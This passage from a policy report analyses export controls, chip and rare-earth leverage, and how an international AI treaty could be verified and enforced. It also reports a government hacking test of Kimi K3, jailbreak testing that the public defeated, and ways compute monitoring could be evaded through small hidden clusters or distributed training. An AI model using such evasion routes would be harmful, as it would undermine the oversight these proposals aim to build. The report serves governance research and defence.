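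A substitute also has to keep up with a fast-growing market. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If China doubled its output every year, it would make eight times as much after three years, but at the current rate world sales would be nearly 16 times as large, so China's share would have halved. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it makes for Google, roughly equal to all the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's middle estimate.

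China's share of the world's chips matters most to someone who wants American companies to stay ahead, but for safety the absolute amount of computing power can matter more. If training a dangerous model takes a certain amount, a developer with a shrinking share of the world's chips can still reach it, and may do so sooner as training methods improve.

### Open-weight models and the dispute over copying

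A target can replace the model instead of the chip. China's developers lead in open-weight models, which no supplier can switch off. A sender's leverage from withholding closed models depends on how much better they are than the open-weight ones.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The testers focused on hacking.

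| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The gap is large on the most dangerous tasks, but the single complete attack matters more for safety than the averages, because it means people outside the control of any American company can now run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network by itself. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found a smaller gap. The overall hacking score is uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark, and hacking may not be typical of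 other skills.

American developers say that Chinese rivals have narrowed the gap partly by copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but most forbid competitors from doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

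This would help explain how companies with few chips stay close behind the leaders, since another company has already paid for the hardest part of the work. The accusation is hard to check because only Anthropic has the account records, and Anthropic benefits commercially from restricting Chinese rivals. DeepSeek has said that one of its earlier models may have been trained unintentionally on answers from OpenAI's models that appeared on ordinary web pages. Chinese developers have also published original methods for training with less computing power, which copying cannot explain.

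A sender could test the claim by watching how Chinese models perform after American developers block the suspect accounts. If copying was the main cause, Chinese models should start to fall behind, especially on the skills the questions focused on. If they keep pace, stricter identity checks will inconvenience honest customers for little gain. Copying is a safety concern either way, because a copied model can inherit dangerous skills without the original's safeguards.

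### Why using a lever gives targets a reason to replace it

Cutting off one country can weaken the sender's leverage over others it never threatened, because they see a greater risk of being cut off themselves and have more reason to build alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access to American AI would cost a country €20 billion and that its government puts the chance at 2% a year. The expected loss is €400 million a year, so a domestic alternative that costs €1 billion a year is not worth building. If the United States then cuts off another country and the government raises its estimate to 10%, the expected loss rises to €2 billion a year and the alternative becomes worth building.

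This assumes that the alternative works. If it would prevent only a quarter of the damage, it would save €500 million a year and still not be worth €1 billion. A target in this position will complain, sign declarations and keep buying. A sender can therefore use a lever repeatedly where substitutes are poor, but should expect to lose it much faster where they are good. The sender can also limit this loss by punishing a specific breach that others can avoid, since they then have less reason to raise their own estimates of the risk to themselves.

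### What allies did after the June 2026 cut-off

The American order that led Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026 is a good test of whether using leverage drives targets away, because it hit allies that had done nothing to provoke it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in those countries had no contractual remedy. If leverage has this effect, it should have appeared there.

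Arguments for "sovereign AI" became more urgent. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, cites the cut-off as proof that the risk is "not abstract". It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool work that requires scale, such as major training runs, while each controls how it uses the results. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar systems, where a buyer may care more about who controls the AI than about its price. Governments would commit in advance to buying from one another, which would give new suppliers customers.

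Governments' actions were more modest. Within weeks of the order, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. On 30 July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. The EU had announced this programme in February 2025, long before the cut-off, and Brookings notes that the public commitment has since shrunk. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and is building models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still cut off its supply of chips. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

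Woodward and Rogoyski explain why allies don't build their own leading AI models. The cost of training one multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protections, including guaranteed access to models, local control over the computers that run them, and open-weight models as a fallback.

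On this evidence, the cut-off changed what allies said more than what they bought, but six months is too short to judge because a large data centre takes years to plan and build. The cheaper measures suggest that the United States will lose leverage over access to models sooner than leverage over chips. A hospital that keeps an open-weight model ready can switch within days if its American supplier disappears, and nobody can recall a model it has already downloaded. The replacement would be weaker and probably Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this fallback is politically more exposed than people assume.

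Washington has considered discouraging such independence. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which said that Pax Silica members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to have been a Chinese-led AI organisation launched in July, but the wording could also cover a project by allies alone. It is not known whether the department sent the letter. Such a demand might slow independent projects, but it might also give allies another reason to want them. The United States could do more to keep its allies' business by promising them notice before any future cut-off and exempting governments and hospitals from it.

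### Rare earths and the American concessions of 2025

China retaliated most effectively with rare earths, a group of metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and electronics. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The two governments were fighting over tariffs and technology, and none of the measures in this dispute concerned AI safety.

| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
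| April | Requires export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | Raises tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% |
| May | Issues licences slowly after a truce on tariffs | Restricts sales of chip design software to China |
| June and July | Agrees to speed up licences | Lifts the software restrictions and agrees to allow H20 sales again |
| September | Tells companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for China | Extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones |
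| 9 October | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Threatens an extra 100% tariff |
| 30 October | Agrees to suspend the October controls for a year | Agrees to suspend the ownership rule for a year and cut tariffs by 10 points |

China's April licensing requirement hurt manufacturers quickly because they kept small stocks. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May for lack of magnets. The October controls went further, copying the approach of the US foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

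It is harder to say how much the pressure contributed to each American concession. Lutnick said in July that H20 sales were part of the agreement on magnets. But Nvidia had lobbied for those sales, and some officials believed they would slow China's chip industry, so the US might eventually have allowed them anyway. The link is clearer for the ownership rule, which Washington suspended about a month after adopting it, in the deal in which China suspended its October controls. The rule would have stopped blacklisted companies from buying through subsidiaries, so retaliation also reopened a path for evasion.

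Leverage from rare earths weakens over time, as leverage from chips does. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But the company's large new magnet factory was not due to start until 2028, which left China with several more years of strong leverage.

The October deal did not settle the dispute. It left China's April licence requirement in place, so Beijing could slow exports again without writing a new rule, and both suspensions were set to expire in November 2026. The United States adopted its rule on rented computing that same month, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. An American official who wants to use chips to obtain safety promises from China therefore has to consider the supply of minerals first, because Beijing can hold out if American manufacturers would run out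 of magnets before Chinese developers ran short of chips.

### China's discouragement of Nvidia purchases

A target can also retaliate by refusing what the sender offers. After the US agreed to allow H20 sales again in July 2025, Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies not to buy it. Epoch AI notes that China then restricted H20 imports. By October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

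Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei, to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington had just cut off, or to hold out for better chips. The last motive fits some of what followed. The United States offered the more powerful H200, and in March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia was starting to manufacture it for Chinese customers, according to Gerut (2026) in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. But the three motives are compatible, since a government that wanted to promote its own chips would also have preferred to import a few good ones in the meantime.

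Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that demand for Nvidia's chips in China remained very high and supported a busy market in smuggled hardware. The Chinese government's refusal of the H20 showed that it would accept a loss its companies would rather avoid. It did not prove that China could do without American chips. An American offer of chips in return for safety testing might appeal to a Chinese developer and still fail, because the developer's government could forbid the purchase.

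### Choosing a response

One symptom can have several causes, so a sender should look for confirmation before acting. In the table, "Stop" means giving up on that lever for this purpose while keeping the demand.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What would confirm it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company imports far more chips than its data centres seem to hold | Diversion | Inspectors cannot find the chips, or two countries' trade figures disagree | Tighten: check large orders before shipment and suspend sales early |
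| A target's subsidiaries rent large clusters abroad | Legal avoidance | Customer records lead to the same parent, and the rule allows it | Tighten the rule, or accept the result |
| Black market prices jump after a new restriction | Strong demand with no legal supply | Prices fall when licensed sales resume | Bargain: offer a legal supply with conditions |
| A government tells its companies not to buy what the sender offers | A policy of replacement, or a bid for better terms | Companies still seek the goods privately, or domestic output covers their needs | Bargain in the first case, stop in the second |
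| A rival's models keep pace although it has few chips | Copying, or better training methods | The gap widens after developers block suspect accounts | Tighten account checks if it widens, otherwise stop adding them |
| Allies announce sovereign AI programmes after a cut-off | Fear of another one | They move contracts and money, not only speeches | Bargain: promise notice and continued access |
| Export licences for a vital material slow down soon after a new control | Retaliation | Shipments recover when the sender relents | Bargain if stocks are short, hold firm if they will outlast the dispute |
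| A threatened loss no longer changes the target's plans or prices | Completed substitution | The target prefers its own product even when it could freely buy the sender's | Stop |

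## Writing incentives and penalties into an international agreement

A government that uses its own chips or market to press others towards safety rules bears the burden alone, and its targets may suspect that it will ask for more later. An international agreement can reduce both problems because its members settle in advance what each must do and what a state loses by refusing, and they impose that loss together. Under the leverage test, this makes the threat more credible and the loss larger, and it gives states that comply more reason to expect that the others will leave them alone.

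Two treaties provide most of the models. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to renounce such weapons and accept inspections. The most detailed draft for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human abilities until researchers know how to control it. Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They concede that governments are not ready to sign it, but it has a clause for almost every choice that negotiators would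 face.

### Who has to join first

An agreement needs enough founding members that other states lose by staying out, but if it can't take effect without particular states, any one of them can block it. The Montreal Protocol took effect once 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled had ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify, including the United States and China. Both have signed but not ratified, and the treaty has never entered into force.

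An AI agreement would almost certainly have to depend on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their draft agreement therefore starts with the United States and China and adds other countries over time.

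The countries that supply chips matter nearly as much. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Only a few supplier countries would have to join, but each of them could wreck the agreement by selling to outsiders. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips and could not easily sign, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the NPT.

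### What members gain and outsiders lose

The Montreal Protocol combined help for members with limits on their trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and stop buying refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from them. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and money from a fund that richer members paid into.

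South Korea at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and expanded its production of CFCs. According to Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), it joined in 1992 after seeing that its exporters would lose access to members' markets. The threat worked partly because South Korean manufacturers could switch to other coolants. A developer that gives up training more capable models has no comparable substitute.

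The NPT offers technology in exchange for safeguards, which are the inspections and records that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. South Korea ratified it in 1975, after Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. North Korea joined in 1985, after the Soviet Union offered it reactors, which never arrived. When inspectors demanded access to suspected sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would withdraw, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. It left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but these did not stop the programme. By then North Korea had little to gain from membership and had already learned how to make plutonium.

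Members can also weaken a treaty by giving its rewards to outsiders. India tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but in 2008 the supplier countries, at American urging, agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. After that, a state useful enough to a leading member could hope for the benefits without the obligations.

Scher and colleagues propose approving sales of AI chips to treaty members by default and denying sales to outsiders by default. Sales of chipmaking machines would need American and Chinese consent even between members, because chips become outdated within a few years, while a factory could supply a state long after it had left the treaty. This is a sensible response to the risk that a state joins, acquires the technology and withdraws. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor how they used it.

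### How large a penalty has to be

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus tried to calculate how large a penalty would be needed to get countries to join a climate agreement. Each country pays the full cost of cutting its own emissions but gets only part of the benefit, so it would rather leave the cuts to others. AI safety rules create a similar temptation. In his model, members of a club adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no coalition that made large cuts was stable. Tariffs of a few per cent brought in most regions when the carbon price was low, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

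The reasoning carries over to an AI agreement. A country should join if

tariff × exports to members × share of the tariff its exporters bear > cost of complying − benefit from its own compliance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that exporters bear half the tariff. The right-hand side is the net cost of joining.

| Yearly exports to members | Net cost of joining | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | €3 billion | 3% |
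| €50 billion | €3 billion | 12% |
| €200 billion | €60 billion | 60% |

The second row shows why the size of the club matters, since a country that sells little to the club's members can ignore a small tariff. The third row describes a case similar to a country whose government sees leading AI companies as a source of national power. The formula is unreliable at tariffs that high because trade would collapse first. Even so, ordinary trade penalties could bring in countries that mainly use AI or host data centres, but would probably not bring in a country that leads in developing it.

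Tariffs have an advantage over chip bans because a small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it. Those countries have little reason to let offenders off, unlike countries that give up chip sales. But a tariff on all goods would conflict with current trade law, as Nordhaus accepted.

### Who judges a breach, and how penalties rise

Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee of ten members examines suspected breaches. The full membership can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend a state's rights under the treaty. When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other parties tied aid to a timetable for closing its factories and restricted its exports. Chayes and Chayes favoured this approach, which suits a state that lacks the means to comply but not one that builds dangerous AI on purpose. Under the NPT, inspectors report to a board that can refer a case to the Security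 Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto.

Scher and colleagues would give the final decision to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Penalties would rise in steps:

1. An accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The council can order an inspection, and the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours.
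3. If the council finds a breach, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

There is a large gap between the last two steps, and the early steps depend on a vote. The drafters could make some penalties automatic, so that no vote is needed. The draft requires every member to update its register of large chip clusters every 90 days. An added clause could stop chip deliveries to any member that missed a deadline until it filed the register. This would work for breaches that anyone can confirm, such as a missing document, but not for disputed evidence about a secret laboratory.

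### When the agreement ends

Limits on AI also delay its benefits, so governments will want to know what would allow them to relax the limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined eight international agreements, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies an achievement that would end it. Most include a duration or rules for how a member can leave. Finke's plan for AI differs from the draft treaty on nearly every point.

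| | Finke | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a two-year extension if members agree | Unlimited |
| Who sets the conditions for relaxing the limits | A new organisation proposes them and members approve them | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Notice before leaving | Four months | Twelve months |
| What a departing state does with its chips | No special rule | Removes or disables its large clusters and chipmaking equipment |

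The outcome of a deadlock matters most. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse every proposed condition until the five years ran out. Under the draft treaty, either great power could keep the limits in place forever by vetoing any change, even if researchers had solved the safety problems.

Finke chose four months' notice because the fastest known construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, and because members should be able to respond if an outsider starts catching up. The same short notice would help a member that wanted to race. The draft treaty, which would require a departing state to hand over its chips, protects the remaining members better, but few governments would promise to do that, and a state that leaves in anger may not keep the promise. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 by giving six months'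 notice, as the treaty allowed, and faced no formal penalty.

It is also hard to define when the limits could safely be relaxed. One possible condition is that skilled testers cannot trick a model into giving harmful answers. Finke cites a system that no tester fully defeated in 3,000 hours of testing, but when its developers opened it to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Another possible condition is a long period without serious AI accidents. But someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident deliberately, and the safe operation of today's models is weak evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

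### What the AI proposals could detect

A penalty deters only states that expect others to notice a breach. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose an international organisation that certifies countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators meet a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national air safety authorities. Members would refuse to import goods whose production used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

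Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also relies on certification but uses a narrower penalty. Only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits, and later add security features to the chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor that would sit beside each AI chip, in a tamper-resistant casing, and check what the chip was doing. It could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed agreed rules, or block uses that broke them.

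| Proposal | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | Missing laws, weak regulators | Military projects, secret training, AI used somewhere in a product's design |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Registered chips that have moved or disappeared | Chips a country makes for itself, how a state uses chips it legally holds |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Large data centres, undeclared clusters, big training runs at declared sites | Small hidden clusters, research by a few people |
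| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Forbidden uses of the chips that carry them, some tampering | Older chips, chips from a secret factory |
| Finke's exit conditions | Whether safety research has met an agreed standard | Breaches, which other measures would have to find |

The draft treaty would go furthest, requiring governments to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site. That threshold is about a forty-seventh of the computing power a data centre can now rent to a Chinese company without an American licence. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

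The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ calculations. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After two years it would be a ninth, so the same 16 chips could match that banned model in about 81 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Inspectors would find this restriction much harder to verify, because a small team can do such research with little equipment. The drafters rely on interviews, and on whistleblowers to whom other members would offer asylum.

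Inspectors also have to find out what declared chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several ways to do this. An inspector could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Operators could also divide their chips into small groups, with connections between groups that are fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for training a large model. Governments could begin physical inspections immediately, but Scher and Thiergart expect most of the other methods to need years of research. A training run spread across many small sites would also be hard to verify.

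Special hardware has limits of its own. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished chip in 1,000 at random and examining it thoroughly. The chance of catching a batch of *n* compromised chips is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is less than 10% for 100 compromised chips, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Random checks would therefore deter a government from altering enough chips for a large training run. They would do little to prevent theft of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough to steal it.

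### If the United States or China breaks the agreement

Suppose American intelligence finds signs that a Chinese ministry is training a banned model at a hidden site. Under the draft treaty, the United States can demand an explanation and ask for an inspection. But the council orders inspections by consensus, so China could veto an inspection of itself and any finding against it. The United States could do the same if China accused it.

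The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its best protection, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. In a council of two, a similar rule would let the accuser start an inspection alone. The draft already limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would reduce the risk of harassment. Adding the rule would clearly improve the draft, although a great power could still refuse to let inspectors in.

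A stronger court would not solve this either. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges.

The remaining penalty is the other side's threat to stop complying. The United States carried out such a threat in 2019, when it left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, citing Russian violations. The threat deters cheating only if the other side can catch up in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other side needs four months to discover a secret training run and three more to restart its own paused programme. The violator then gains a seven-month lead. If it needs a year to reach an irreversible advantage, it gains little by cheating. If AI speeds up research so much that it needs only six months, the other side will restart too late to stop it.

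The draft also allows a member to attack data centres on "credible evidence", without the council's approval. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so a smaller state might take the threat of such an attack seriously. The threat is much harder to believe between nuclear powers, because carrying it out could start a war.

The other proposals have the same problem. Members of a certification scheme could refuse American or Chinese goods, but doing so would greatly harm most of them. Denying chips to China could hurt it until it makes enough of its own, but the same threat is weak against the United States because chip suppliers need American technology. Hardware switches come closest to a penalty that nobody can veto. Scher and colleagues mention that the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres and use them to shut the centres down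 after a breach. But a government could also use such a switch in a trade dispute, and Beijing has already raised security concerns about an Nvidia chip.

Publicity can end a breach on a great power's territory without any penalty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. This was an easy case, because the factories were breaking Chinese law and China lost little by closing them. Scientists could also measure the gas from outside China, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

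### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced in writing that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The American fact sheet uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected that wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not confirm Trump's claim that Xi Jinping liked it.

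The fact sheet does not say what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Either government could therefore stay silent about a serious accident and claim to have kept the agreement. A channel is also useful only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

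Officials made larger claims in November, but only in speech. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that on 10 November the Treasury Secretary said both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had promised only to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their governments put that promise in writing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also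 reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not describe them, so it is weak evidence of any commitment.

No reported outcome commits the United States or China to limit training, admit inspectors or accept a penalty. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology because, he said, the country led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China did not get relief from chip controls in return for talking about safety. The American rule on rented computing took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen.

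Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that begins with declarations and communication channels. Later steps include yearly confidential reports on each side's most important AI systems and advance notice of very large training runs. By the end of November the two governments had started on the channels but not on the reports. They could first take the smaller step of defining what counts as an incident and setting a deadline for reporting one. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986.

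### Middle powers as brokers and enforcers

If the two great powers don't trust each other's reports, a third country might check them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes this case for South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skill and ties to both sides. Nobody can fully explain how an advanced model reaches its answers, so Tran argues that trust has to come from institutions that certify and audit such models. A middle power that runs a respected institution of this kind could gain influence over both rivals.

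Middle powers have done similar work before. In 1976, governments accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of experts to study how earthquake sensors could detect nuclear tests. Their work led to the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty isn't in force. For AI, a neutral country could host the data centre where inspectors rerun samples of declared work. It could also help check the design of special hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build one of two matching processors, so that a chip locks if their results differ. Other countries could trust this design as long as the blocs did not conspire.

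But the great powers may not want a broker. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites directly, and Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to insist on their own checks. A state that benefits from ambiguity also has some reason to preserve it, and the strategies Tran describes include delaying commitments and keeping ties to both camps. And Washington already sees Singapore as a diversion risk.

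Middle powers would find it harder to enforce an agreement than to broker one. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together stop much of the world's supply of advanced chips, which would hurt either great power. But all four depend on the United States for their security, which limits them as it limited the Dutch over ASML. If they acted against China, Beijing would see this as an American embargo rather than a neutral penalty. Middle powers could help punish a smaller state, but they could probably punish one great power only with the other's support.

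Other countries can build the means of verification without waiting for America or China. Sweden made its proposal for verifying a nuclear test ban 20 years before governments signed the treaty. Singapore or India could start in the same way, with a small data centre where American and Chinese inspectors practise checking declared training runs that contain no secrets.
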